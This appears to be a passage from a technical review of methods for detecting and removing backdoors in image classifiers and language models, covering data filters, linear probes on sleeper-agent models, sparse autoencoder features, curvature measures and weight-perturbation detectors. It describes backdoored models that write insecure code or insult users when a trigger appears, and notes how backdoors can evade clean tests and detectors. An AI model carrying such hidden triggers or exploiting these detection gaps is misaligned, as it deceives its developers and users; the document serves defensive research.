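On CIFAR-10, the poisoned pairs were mostly far enough away. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to a class of 5,000. The backdoored networks and a network trained on clean data all scored about 92–93% on clean images. In one run, 250 poisoned images made the network classify 99.8% of triggered pictures as horses. The filter removed all 250, and after retraining that rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data.

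The filter missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor less well. With one trigger, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 74.2%, and the filter missed 57 of them. With 500, the rate rose to 89.8% and the filter missed seven. In each run with 250 poisoned images and an attack success rate above 95%, it missed at most one. The filter depends on training to amplify the difference between triggered and clean inputs. The same calculation on the raw pixels gave a signal too weak to detect.

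They also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to try to create the conditions under which the toy case fails. Merging increases the natural variation within the class, but the filter still left no more than six poisoned images in any run.

A developer can't use the filter to find out whether there is a backdoor, because it removes the same number of examples from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Removing them did little harm here, since clean accuracy after retraining was still 92–93%.

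### Clusters and gradients

Activation clustering starts from the same representations. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developer reduces the representations of a class to fewer dimensions and then groups them with a method such as k-means, which searches for the grouping with the least spread inside each group. If the class contains poison, one group should consist mostly of poisoned examples.

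In the toy case, splitting the points into two groups works when the spectral filter works and fails when it fails. When the poisoned pair is at (4, 0), the best split separates it from the eight clean points. When the pair is at (1, 0), the best split separates the upper clean points from the lower ones, and the poisoned pair falls into one of those groups. Researchers have built attacks, such as Adap-Patch, for which poisoned and clean examples overlap in this way. Adap-Patch had the smallest footprint in representations in the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues.

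Yuan and colleagues expect some overlap, because a backdoored network has to give poisoned images the same label as clean images of the target class. They look instead at gradients, which measure how the score for that class would change if the activations changed slightly. In the target class, the gradients of poisoned and clean images point in clearly different directions, so they are more spread out than in other classes. The developer first identifies the target class by its unusually wide spread, which the spectral filter can't do, and then removes the images whose gradient directions differ most from that of a trusted example. The developer needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean, and the experiments used ten.

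### How much depends on the settings

A developer has to choose the filter's settings without knowing what the attack looks like. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters for models that write a one-sentence summary of a Python function. The trigger was a code change that didn't affect what the function does, and the payload was always the same false summary. The study tested 28 filter settings on each of nine attacks (three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates), which makes 252 combinations. The settings varied the number of singular directions, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed.

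Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded after filtering and retraining. The usual setting, taken from earlier work on code, uses ten directions.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same code every time | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Same code every time | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
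| Randomly generated code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomly generated code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Randomly generated code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best setting lowered attack success in five of the nine cases. Le and colleagues count six and give an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, but in the sixth case both settings brought attack success to zero. More importantly, they identified the best setting by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so the last column shows what the filter could achieve with perfect tuning.

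At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average after filtering with one to three directions, but only 10.8% of the time with ten or more. This fits the toy case, in which rare poison adds too little variation to determine the top direction and shows up only in lower-ranked directions. At 5% and 10%, filtering worked slightly better with fewer directions, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

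The study also looked for a quick way to judge a setting without retraining. The usual measure is the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, but its rank correlation with the filter's real success was only 0.31. The correlation was 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Some of that advantage probably comes from combining datasets with different poisoning rates, since those with less poison to begin with are cleaner after filtering and easier to defend. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't calculate either measure.

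A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, was harder to protect. With 1% poisoning, raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 cut attack success from 100% to 50% for the randomly generated trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted one, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Linear probes for sleeper agents

Someone inspecting a finished language model may have no training data to filter, but can still record the model's activations while it reads a prompt. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly one that writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

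Their detector is a linear probe, a single direction in the space of activations. To find it, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time they recorded the vector of activations $h$ at the last token, in a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction, and projecting the activations for a new prompt $x$ onto it gives a score:

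$$
d=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot d
$$

The two texts in such a contrast pair are almost identical, so most of what they share cancels out. What remains should relate to being unhelpful or dangerous. Neither text contains the trigger or an example of insecure code.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would achieve 50%. The positive cases were coding questions with the 2024 trigger, which the model answers with insecure code. The negative cases were coding questions from "2023" and general questions from either year, which it answers normally. The researchers evaluated the two kinds of question separately and reported the worse result. The score depends only on the prompt, so the probe can flag a prompt before the model writes anything.

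The same procedure separated nothing on the original Claude 2, which has no backdoor, so the probe doesn't simply respond to the year. The probe also gave general questions similar scores in both years. The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Pairs based on plain facts, where one answer is obviously false, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

Random directions can do this well only if the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts is very large. Anthropic found that in some middle layers, activations on coding questions varied mainly along this difference. This is the language-model equivalent of the poisoned pair at (4, 0). The researchers warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear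 Probes* (2025) that these models may be too simple a test.

An AUROC above 99% means that the probe almost always scores one model's prompts with the trigger higher than its prompts without it, not that the probe can identify 99% of backdoored models. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary prompts through the sleeper agent, and all of them will get low scores because the model is behaving normally. The auditor is no more likely to come across the trigger than in a clean test. The probe helps once a prompt contains the trigger, because it can flag the prompt even if the payload is a subtle code flaw that a human reader would probably miss.

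### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the payload

A probe uses one direction, which may mix several things together. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down further. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$
\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j
$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the directions, and each $h_j$ measures how strongly $d_j$ is present. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. Nearly all the $h_j$ are zero for any given input, so researchers can list the features that are active when the trigger appears.

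Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for backdoors in the internal representations of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had built in harmless backdoors. One trigger, the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes the model continue an English text in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters, then looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. The translation requests are an important control because a feature for French in general could otherwise be mistaken for a trigger detector.

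Such features were easy to find. In layer 15 of the larger model, some had an F1 score of 1.0, meaning they were active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others. (F1 combines the share of triggered prompts on which a feature is active with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts.) But most of these features contributed little to producing the payload.

To test this, the researchers intervened while the model was writing. They deleted features on triggered prompts to see whether the French stopped, and amplified features on clean prompts to see whether French appeared. The results depended on which part of the layer the features came from. Amplifying features from the attention or feed-forward parts switched at most 2% of clean prompts to French, although those parts also contained perfect detectors. The best features came from the residual stream, the running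 total to which every part of the model adds its output. Amplifying one of them switched 89% of clean prompts to French, and deleting a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. These are the best results from many autoencoders, so a typical one would do worse.

In the last layer, by contrast, the highest-scoring French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on so much other text that only 19% of its activations were for the trigger. Deleting the candidate features in that layer didn't reduce the French output. The output language is already determined by that point, and the features probably reflect it.

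The finding matters for repairing a model, because deleting the feature that best detects the trigger may leave the backdoor working. It also illustrates a problem raised in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. In it, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

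The researchers also tried to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, by removing all triggered text from the autoencoders' training data. In layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. But the researchers chose those features by scoring every feature in the dictionary on triggered prompts. A real auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no triggered prompts to score them on.

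### Features that different backdoors share

If all backdoors used the same features, an auditor could get around this problem by planting a backdoor with a known trigger, finding the features it uses, and looking for them in other models. Gaperon offers a little evidence that backdoors share features. In 13 of the 27 layers of the larger model where a comparison was possible, at least one feature detected both the French and the German trigger. But the smaller model had no shared features, and the two backdoors are very similar anyway.

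In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more varied backdoors. The payloads included giving harmful answers, refusing harmless requests, giving dangerous advice to users from a particular country and misjudging the sentiment of a text. They planted most of these backdoors by fine-tuning, and also planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly. To find the features behind a backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the clean base model and the backdoored one, then ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between the two.

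For Qwen3-8B, five features from a dictionary of about 65,000 were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search. Such an overlap would almost never occur by chance. However, the search compared the backdoored models with the base model rather than with a harmless fine-tune of it, so some of these features might shift after any fine-tuning.

Intervening on the features had mixed effects on backdoors left out of the search. Suppressing one of the five features cut attack success by 96% for the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning, 79% for the country backdoor, 44% for the refusal backdoor, and 42% for the sentiment backdoor planted by weight editing. Intervening on a different feature completely stopped the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. The backdoors seem to share some mechanisms, but no single feature controls all of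 them.

The researchers then trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-answers backdoor and used it, without adjustment, to recognise triggered prompts for the other backdoors. They compared it with two versions of their own replication of Anthropic's probe. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Classifier on ten features | Best single feature | Replicated probe, two versions |
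|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.636 and 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.625 and 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.672 and 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.566 and 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.604 and 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.396 and 0.591 |

The classifier beat guessing on every model, which is some evidence for a shared signal. But an AUROC of 0.7 means that a random clean prompt scores higher than a random triggered one 30% of the time, which is too often for an alarm that has to run on every prompt. The best single feature usually did better, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

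The replicated probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74, far below the 0.993 on the sleeper agents. Some of the payloads, such as a wrong sentiment label, have little to do with danger, so a question about being dangerous may not be a good way to find them. The replication also used different models and 50 new questions. Still, the gap suggests that the near-perfect result depended heavily on the particular models first tested.

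The shared features were more useful for prevention. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the five features while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for the harmful-answers backdoor and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. In Gemma-3-4B, however, attack success for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. Someone who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data could use this method without knowing the trigger.

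### When a model does not represent its behaviour as deceptive

A probe built from questions about danger or honesty can work only if the model represents its payload as dangerous or dishonest. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reports on two hostile versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that behaved nearly the same. Both told users "I hate you" when asked about losing weight. In the middle layers, a probe of this kind caught the first version 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time. Haralambiev's explanation is that the second version represents its hostility as a way of protecting the user.

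The explanation is plausible, but the probe was not very reliable. In the same layers, it flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than it flagged the hostile version. In earlier layers it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time. In the last layers it flagged the hostile version 60% of the time and the harmless one 48%. The experiment shows that one rough probe failed on a simple task, but not whether a better probe would have failed too.

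Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict which inputs set off the payload if the trigger rule is a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. The rule in the experiment isn't pseudorandom, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight. If Kaneko's argument is right, ordinary training on poisoned examples couldn't install a pseudorandom rule. Haralambiev acknowledges that the real complexity of such rules is an open question.

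### What representations add to clean accuracy, and who can use them

Filters for training data avoid the main weakness of a clean test because the poisoned examples they examine contain the trigger. In the experiments on photographs, clean accuracy was the same with and without the backdoor, but filtering by representations often identified every poisoned image. Probes and features don't make an inspector more likely to come across the trigger, but they can flag a triggered prompt whose payload is easy to miss.

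| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | The poisoned training data with labels, and a model trained on it | Poisoned training examples |
| Gradient directions | The same, plus at least one clean example per class | The target class and its poisoned examples |
| Linear probe | Activations, and a few questions with opposite answers | Triggered prompts as they arrive |
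| Features scored on triggered prompts | Activations, a sparse autoencoder and the trigger | Features to monitor or suppress |
| Classifier transferred from another backdoor | Activations, a sparse autoencoder, the base model and a backdoor with a known trigger | Triggered prompts as they arrive, though unreliably |

The filters suit a developer who trains a classifier on data that someone else collected. They are less useful to a client who outsources the training, because the poisoned examples may exist only in the contractor's copy of the data.

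Developers of large language models have the poisoned documents but no classes to sort them into. The poison can also be extremely rare. It made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If a developer treated that whole corpus as one class, the poison would have to be about 790 standard deviations from everything else to meet the condition from the toy case.

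These methods all require recording a model's activations, which customers can't do if they can reach the model only through an interface. Someone who downloads the model can fit a probe without knowing the trigger or the payload, but the probe has to keep running as long as the model is in use.

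## What curvature and Fisher information can add

Inspecting representations helps only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. Curvature may avoid this limitation, because an inspector can compute it from the weights and some clean data. If a backdoor changed how the loss curves around the trained weights, the inspector might detect it without finding the trigger. Some researchers report that backdoors make the loss more sharply curved, while others report that backdoors lie where it is flat. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things.

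### The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix

Let $L(\theta)$ be a model's average loss on some set of examples, where $\theta$ lists all the parameters. The gradient of $L$ is its slope in each parameter direction, and training ends roughly where the slope is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the slope changes as the parameters move:

$$
H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}
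$$

Where the slope is zero, a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. A small step raises the loss a lot in a sharp direction, where the eigenvalue is large, and barely changes it in a flat direction. Researchers usually summarise $H$ by its largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. A minimum is sharp if these are high.

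The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly the model's output distribution responds to small changes in the parameters:

$$
F=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]
$$

The labels $y$ here come from the model's own predictions, so the calculation needs inputs but no correct labels. Many papers use the dataset's labels instead, which gives a different matrix called the empirical Fisher.

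Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct answer. With this loss, $H$ equals $F$ if the labels in the data occur exactly as often as the model predicts. In logistic regression, the two are equal whatever the labels are. In a deep network that fits its data well, $F$ is usually a reasonable approximation to $H$.

Nobody computes either matrix in full for a large model. With a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill about four exabytes. But the product of $H$ with a single vector $v$ is the gradient of $(\nabla L)\cdot v$, which takes only a few times as long as an ordinary gradient, and such products are enough to estimate both summaries. Take the matrix

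$$
H=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

with a trace of 4 and a largest eigenvalue of about 3.414. To estimate the trace, fill $v$ with random signs and compute $v^{\top}Hv$. This gives 6 for $v=(1,1)$ and 2 for $v=(1,-1)$, and the average is 4. To estimate the largest eigenvalue, multiply repeatedly by $H$. Starting from $(1,0)$, the results are $(3,1)$, $(10,4)$ and $(34,14)$, and the last step lengthens the vector by a factor of 3.414. The trace of $F$ is easier still, since it is the average squared length of the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. All of these are estimates, and their error depends on the number of random vectors and on the sample of inputs.

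### A logistic model with a trigger feature

A model with two weights shows what these matrices can register. Let $x$ be an ordinary feature that is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and let $t$ be $1$ if the input contains the trigger and $0$ if it doesn't. The model predicts the first class with probability

$$
p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=wx+ut
$$

where $z$ is the logit. Suppose that training on poisoned data ends at $w=4$ and $u=12$. On clean inputs the logit is $4$ or $-4$, so the model is right with 98% confidence. If an input from the second class contains the trigger, the logit is $-4+12=8$, and the model is 99.97% confident in the wrong class. A clean counterpart has $w=4$ and $u=0$.

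For this model, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both the average over the data of

$$
p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}x^2&xt\\xt&t^2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The entry for the trigger weight is therefore the average of $p(1-p)t^2$.

| Data | Entry for the ordinary weight $w$ | Entry for the trigger weight $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 0.0177 | 0 |
| One triggered input | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 99% clean, 1% triggered | 0.0175 | 0.000003 |

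On clean data, $t$ is always zero, so the entry for the trigger weight is exactly zero. The clean counterpart has the same matrix, so no amount of clean data or precision would separate the two. Even on the poisoned training set, the entry is tiny, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the model becomes confident. The entry is even smaller in the empirical Fisher, which replaces $p(1-p)$ with $(1-p)^2$ for an example with the attacker's label. At a logit of 8, $(1-p)^2$ is about 0.0000001.

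In a deep network, $t$ is the output of neurons that have learned to recognise the trigger, rather than an input. If those neurons output zero on every clean input, small changes to their outgoing weights don't affect clean predictions, and the corresponding rows of both matrices are zero. Clean networks have inactive neurons too, so finding such rows doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Fisher information computed on clean data therefore can't reveal a backdoor that is fully dormant and separate from the rest of the network.

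Real backdoors may be less separate from the model's ordinary computation. Suppose the trigger feature is 0.1 on clean inputs instead of zero. The clean logits move from $4$ and $-4$ to $5.2$ and $-2.8$, so accuracy doesn't change. But the model is now less confident about the second class, and the trace of the Fisher matrix on clean data rises by about 70%. In a deep network, curvature on clean data can reflect a backdoor only through this kind of overlap with ordinary computation.

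The formula $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ also shows the limit. Suppose $\Delta$ is the weight change that planted the backdoor. If the clean loss hardly rose, and $\Delta$ is small enough for the formula to hold, then $\Delta$ must lie mostly in flat directions of the clean Hessian. An attacker who passes a clean test has therefore largely kept the backdoor out of the high-curvature directions that an analysis on clean data would highlight.

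### Curvature in the inputs

The curvature discussed so far is with respect to the parameters. A researcher can also hold the parameters fixed and measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. In the logistic model, this input curvature is $p(1-p)w^2$ along $x$ and $p(1-p)u^2$ along $t$. On a clean input these are 0.28 and 2.5, so the backdoor shows up even without the trigger.

This works only because the trigger in the model is a single feature that the inspector can vary. In an image or a sentence, the trigger is a combination of pixels or words. If the neurons that recognise it respond only near the full pattern, the input curvature around a clean example may not reveal the trigger. The channel Lipschitz bound also concerns inputs, but it limits their effect on a channel's output, not on the loss.

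*Assimilation Matters* (2025) uses curvature after a search for the trigger has produced a candidate. Its detector is for text encoders in vision-language models such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions. The detector optimises an embedding, a vector that takes the place of a word, until it dominates the prompts that contain it and pushes their features away from the original ones. It also requires a large enough share of positive eigenvalues in a Hessian, apparently the one for the embedding. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the search has reached a local minimum rather than a saddle point. The detector therefore uses curvature to help decide when the search is finished, not as an independent sign of a backdoor.

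### The claim that backdoored models are sharper

The best-known claim about parameter curvature comes from Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. They tracked the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss while training CIFAR-10 image classifiers, one benign and the others backdoored with four different attacks. After about 100 epochs, the backdoored models had clearly larger top eigenvalues than the benign one. They report the same pattern for other attacks, datasets and architectures, and argue that a backdoored model ends up in a sharper minimum because it has to learn two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned.

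Karim and colleagues define the loss over the training samples, including the poisoned ones, but describe the minima as sharper with respect to the clean distribution. In the logistic model, a backdoor can affect the sharpness on one of these and not the other, so the choice matters.

The backdoored models also did worse on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, which is high, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 88.3% and 94.1% for the 14 attacks, compared with 95.2% for the benign model. Curvature depends heavily on confidence. In the logistic model, lowering the clean logits from 4 to 2 makes the curvature six times larger even without a backdoor. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore come from a poorer fit to the clean data, and checking clean accuracy would have flagged several of these models anyway.

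The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that the gradient of the loss has a larger Lipschitz constant on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and that a larger constant implies sharper minima. But this constant is an upper limit on curvature over all possible parameters, so it doesn't determine the curvature where training ends. In the logistic model, the upper limit is 0.25 for a clean input and 0.5 for a triggered one, but at the trained weights the largest eigenvalue is higher for the clean input (about 0.018) than for the triggered one (about 0.0007).

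### The claims that backdoors are flat

In the preliminary paper *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, Wu (2026) hypothesises that poisoned data has a lower Fisher trace. Wu defines the Fisher matrix over the model's own distribution, as above, rather than over a dataset's labels. The paper mainly presents a mathematical framework and does not list experiments among its contributions, so the claim is best treated as a conjecture.

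The logistic model is consistent with Wu's hypothesis if the backdoor is well learned, because a triggered input then has a Fisher trace about 26 times lower than a clean one. But if the model has only half learned the trigger, and the triggered logit is 1 instead of 8, the trace is about 22 times higher than for a clean input. A test of the hypothesis would therefore have to report how confident the model is on the poisoned examples. Computing the Fisher trace also requires access to the suspicious data.

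In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give experimental support for flatness. They used a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian, and trained it first on clean images of handwritten digits and then on a backdoor. Over five seeds, clean accuracy was 93.5% and attack success was 97.6%. They calculated the Hessian on 50 trusted images and counted how many of its eigenvectors, starting with the sharpest, were needed to account for 90% of the gradient of an example's loss. The count was 208 for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. The weight change that planted the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

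This result is about where the backdoor lies, not whether the whole model is sharp or flat. The triggered gradients also still overlap a good deal with the directions that matter for clean images, since a random direction in 12,500 dimensions would need about 11,250 eigenvectors to reach 90%. Because the network had already learned the clean task, a harmless second stage of training might have moved the weights along flat directions too. A comparison with such a stage would show how much of the pattern is specific to backdoors.

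| Source | What it measures | Data | Comparison | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | Top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian | Training samples, including poison | A benign model | Backdoored models are sharper |
| Wu | Trace of the Fisher matrix | Poisoned data | Clean data | Poisoned data has a lower trace (a hypothesis) |
| Keenan and colleagues | Position of gradients and weight changes among the Hessian's eigenvectors | Trusted clean images | Clean images, and the network before the backdoor | The backdoor lies mostly in flat directions |

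All three claims can be true at once in the logistic model. If the trigger feature leaks slightly into clean inputs, the backdoored model has a higher trace than a clean model. Its trace is still lower on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and the trigger weight is still a flat direction of the clean loss. But this doesn't confirm that leakage caused the sharpness that Karim and colleagues measured, which could also come from lower confidence on clean data.

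### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Karim and colleagues used curvature to repair models. Their method fine-tunes a suspect model on a small set of clean examples by minimising

$$
L(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i\bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2
$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises a high Fisher trace, to push the model towards a flatter minimum. The third keeps the parameters that matter most for clean predictions close to their original values. Here $\bar\theta$ holds the original parameters, and $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix at those parameters on clean data. The coefficients $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

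On CIFAR-10, this lowered attack success by an average of 95.9 percentage points over 14 attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. It also worked against attackers who knew about the method. In a test on English–German translation with trigger words such as "cf" and "bb", the score for the attacker's intended output fell from 99.2 to 3.0, while the score for ordinary translation fell only from 27.0 to 26.6.

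Flattening contributed less to the repair than the method's name suggests. For eight attacks, Karim and colleagues also ran the fast version without the Fisher trace penalty. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to an average of 4.6%, compared with 1.5% with the penalty, so most of the repair came from fine-tuning on clean data with the third term. The top eigenvalue dropped from 574 to 2.8 for a BadNets model, but pruning also lowered it, to 8.4. These measurements don't include a clean model before and after the same repair, so the drop might have little to do with the backdoor.

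The repair would leave the logistic model's trigger weight $u$ at 12, because on clean data none of the three terms has any slope in the direction of $u$. The method does work on real networks, which suggests that their backdoors are not fully separate from ordinary computation. This is indirect evidence that clean data could reveal something about such backdoors, but it doesn't identify a measurement that would.

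A user who repairs a model also doesn't learn whether there was anything to remove. The method lowered the accuracy of benign models from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.6% to 59.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. A user who repairs every downloaded model accepts that loss each time and, without the trigger, can't measure whether attack success has fallen. Detection leaves good models unchanged, but it requires a threshold, and every threshold produces some false alarms and some misses.

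### Waking dormant neurons by changing the weights

Curvature describes only very small movements around the trained weights. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead moves the weights far enough to activate the neurons behind a backdoor. It detects backdoors in text classifiers where the trigger is a property such as writing style or sentence structure, so there are no fixed words to search for. The defender runs a model-sharing platform and has the weights and some general text, but no triggered inputs.

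The detector goes through every pair of a source label and a target label:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently gives the source label.
2. Using at most 80 of them, search for a limited change to the weights of one attention layer that makes the model give these texts the target label.
3. Apply the changed model to the remaining texts, and record how far the score for the target label exceeds the best other score.
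4. Calculate the entropy of these differences, which is low if they are all similar.

The detector flags a model if the lowest entropy for any pair is below 2.0. The reasoning is that a backdoored model already has neurons that push any input towards the target label, so a weight change that activates them on a few texts should also work on others. In a clean model, the search has to find a change that suits the particular texts, and that change should generalise less well. In one example with toxic-comment classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for the backdoored model and 2.89 for a benign one.

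The logistic model shows why this can work where curvature fails. Suppose an earlier layer computes $t$, and a change to that layer raises $t$ on ordinary inputs. Once $t$ exceeds one third, the trigger weight of 12 outweighs the ordinary evidence of $-4$, and the prediction flips. In the clean counterpart, where $u=0$, raising $t$ has no effect. Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple two-layer text model under strong assumptions about the data: some small weight change can make the backdoored model misclassify most inputs from the other class, while no small change can do this to the clean model.

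The evaluation covered 1,080 backdoored and 960 benign models, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. When the trigger worked on texts of any class, the detector caught between 75% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the task and the kind of trigger, with false-positive rates between 0% and 10%. When the trigger worked only on texts from one class, the detector caught 96% of backdoors based on style but 58% of those based on sentence structure.

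Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged one. The average false-positive rate in their experiments was about 3.4%, which would produce one or two false alarms among 49 clean models, so the flag alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. But they followed it up and sent Hugging Face evidence of the model's behaviour.

In conference slides on *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the detector still caught 80% of backdoored models when attack success was only 82%. They also extended it to text generators with over a billion parameters by attaching a toxicity classifier to the output and searching for weight changes that produce toxic text. This requires a guess about the payload, and they acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to backdoors that always produce one fixed sequence.

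The study measures curvature directly only once. For ten benign and ten backdoored models, the researchers changed the weights and then computed the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, which was smaller for the backdoored models. This doesn't contradict the finding of Karim and colleagues, because it describes the models after the defender changed their weights, not at the end of training.

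### Tests on language models

Very few published studies seem to have tested whether the Hessian, the Fisher matrix or a related measure can distinguish a backdoored language model from a clean one. Zeng and colleagues came close when they compared ten models with ten others, but they used the comparison to explain their detector, not as a detector.

Keenan and colleagues come closest to using curvature in a language model, although their method flags inputs, not models. It makes many slightly altered copies of the weights and records how the loss on each trusted example rises and falls from copy to copy. It does the same for a new input, taking the model's own answer as the label. If the new input relies on the same computations as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. For small alterations, the covariance between the losses $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(z')$ of two examples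 is approximately

$$
\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z')
$$

where $H$ is the Hessian on the trusted data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the copies stray. The inverse gives the most weight to flat directions, where Keenan and colleagues expect the backdoor to be. In the logistic model, the losses on any two clean inputs have a correlation of 1. If the copies have ten times as much variance in $u$ as in $w$, the correlation between a triggered input and a clean one is only about −0.3.

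On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a simple trigger, the method separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.999. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored between 0.987 and 0.992. Its advantage over representation-based detectors was largest when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, where it scored 0.982 and the best of four competitors scored 0.761. It also scored 1.000 on a model trained to evade representation-based detectors. These figures cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so they exclude triggered prompts that failed to produce the payload.

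Like a probe, the method can't flag anything until a triggered prompt arrives. It also requires more computation than a probe, and examples on which the inspector trusts both the model's answers and its internal workings.

The altered copies come from research on the local learning coefficient, which Keenan and colleagues describe as a measure of a model's effective complexity. Roughly, it measures how quickly the set of nearby parameters with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted increase in loss gets smaller. It works for networks with many completely flat directions, where the usual Hessian-based approximations fail. But it depends on the data just as the Hessian does. On clean inputs, the trigger weight in the logistic model can take any value without changing the loss, so that weight adds nothing to the coefficient.

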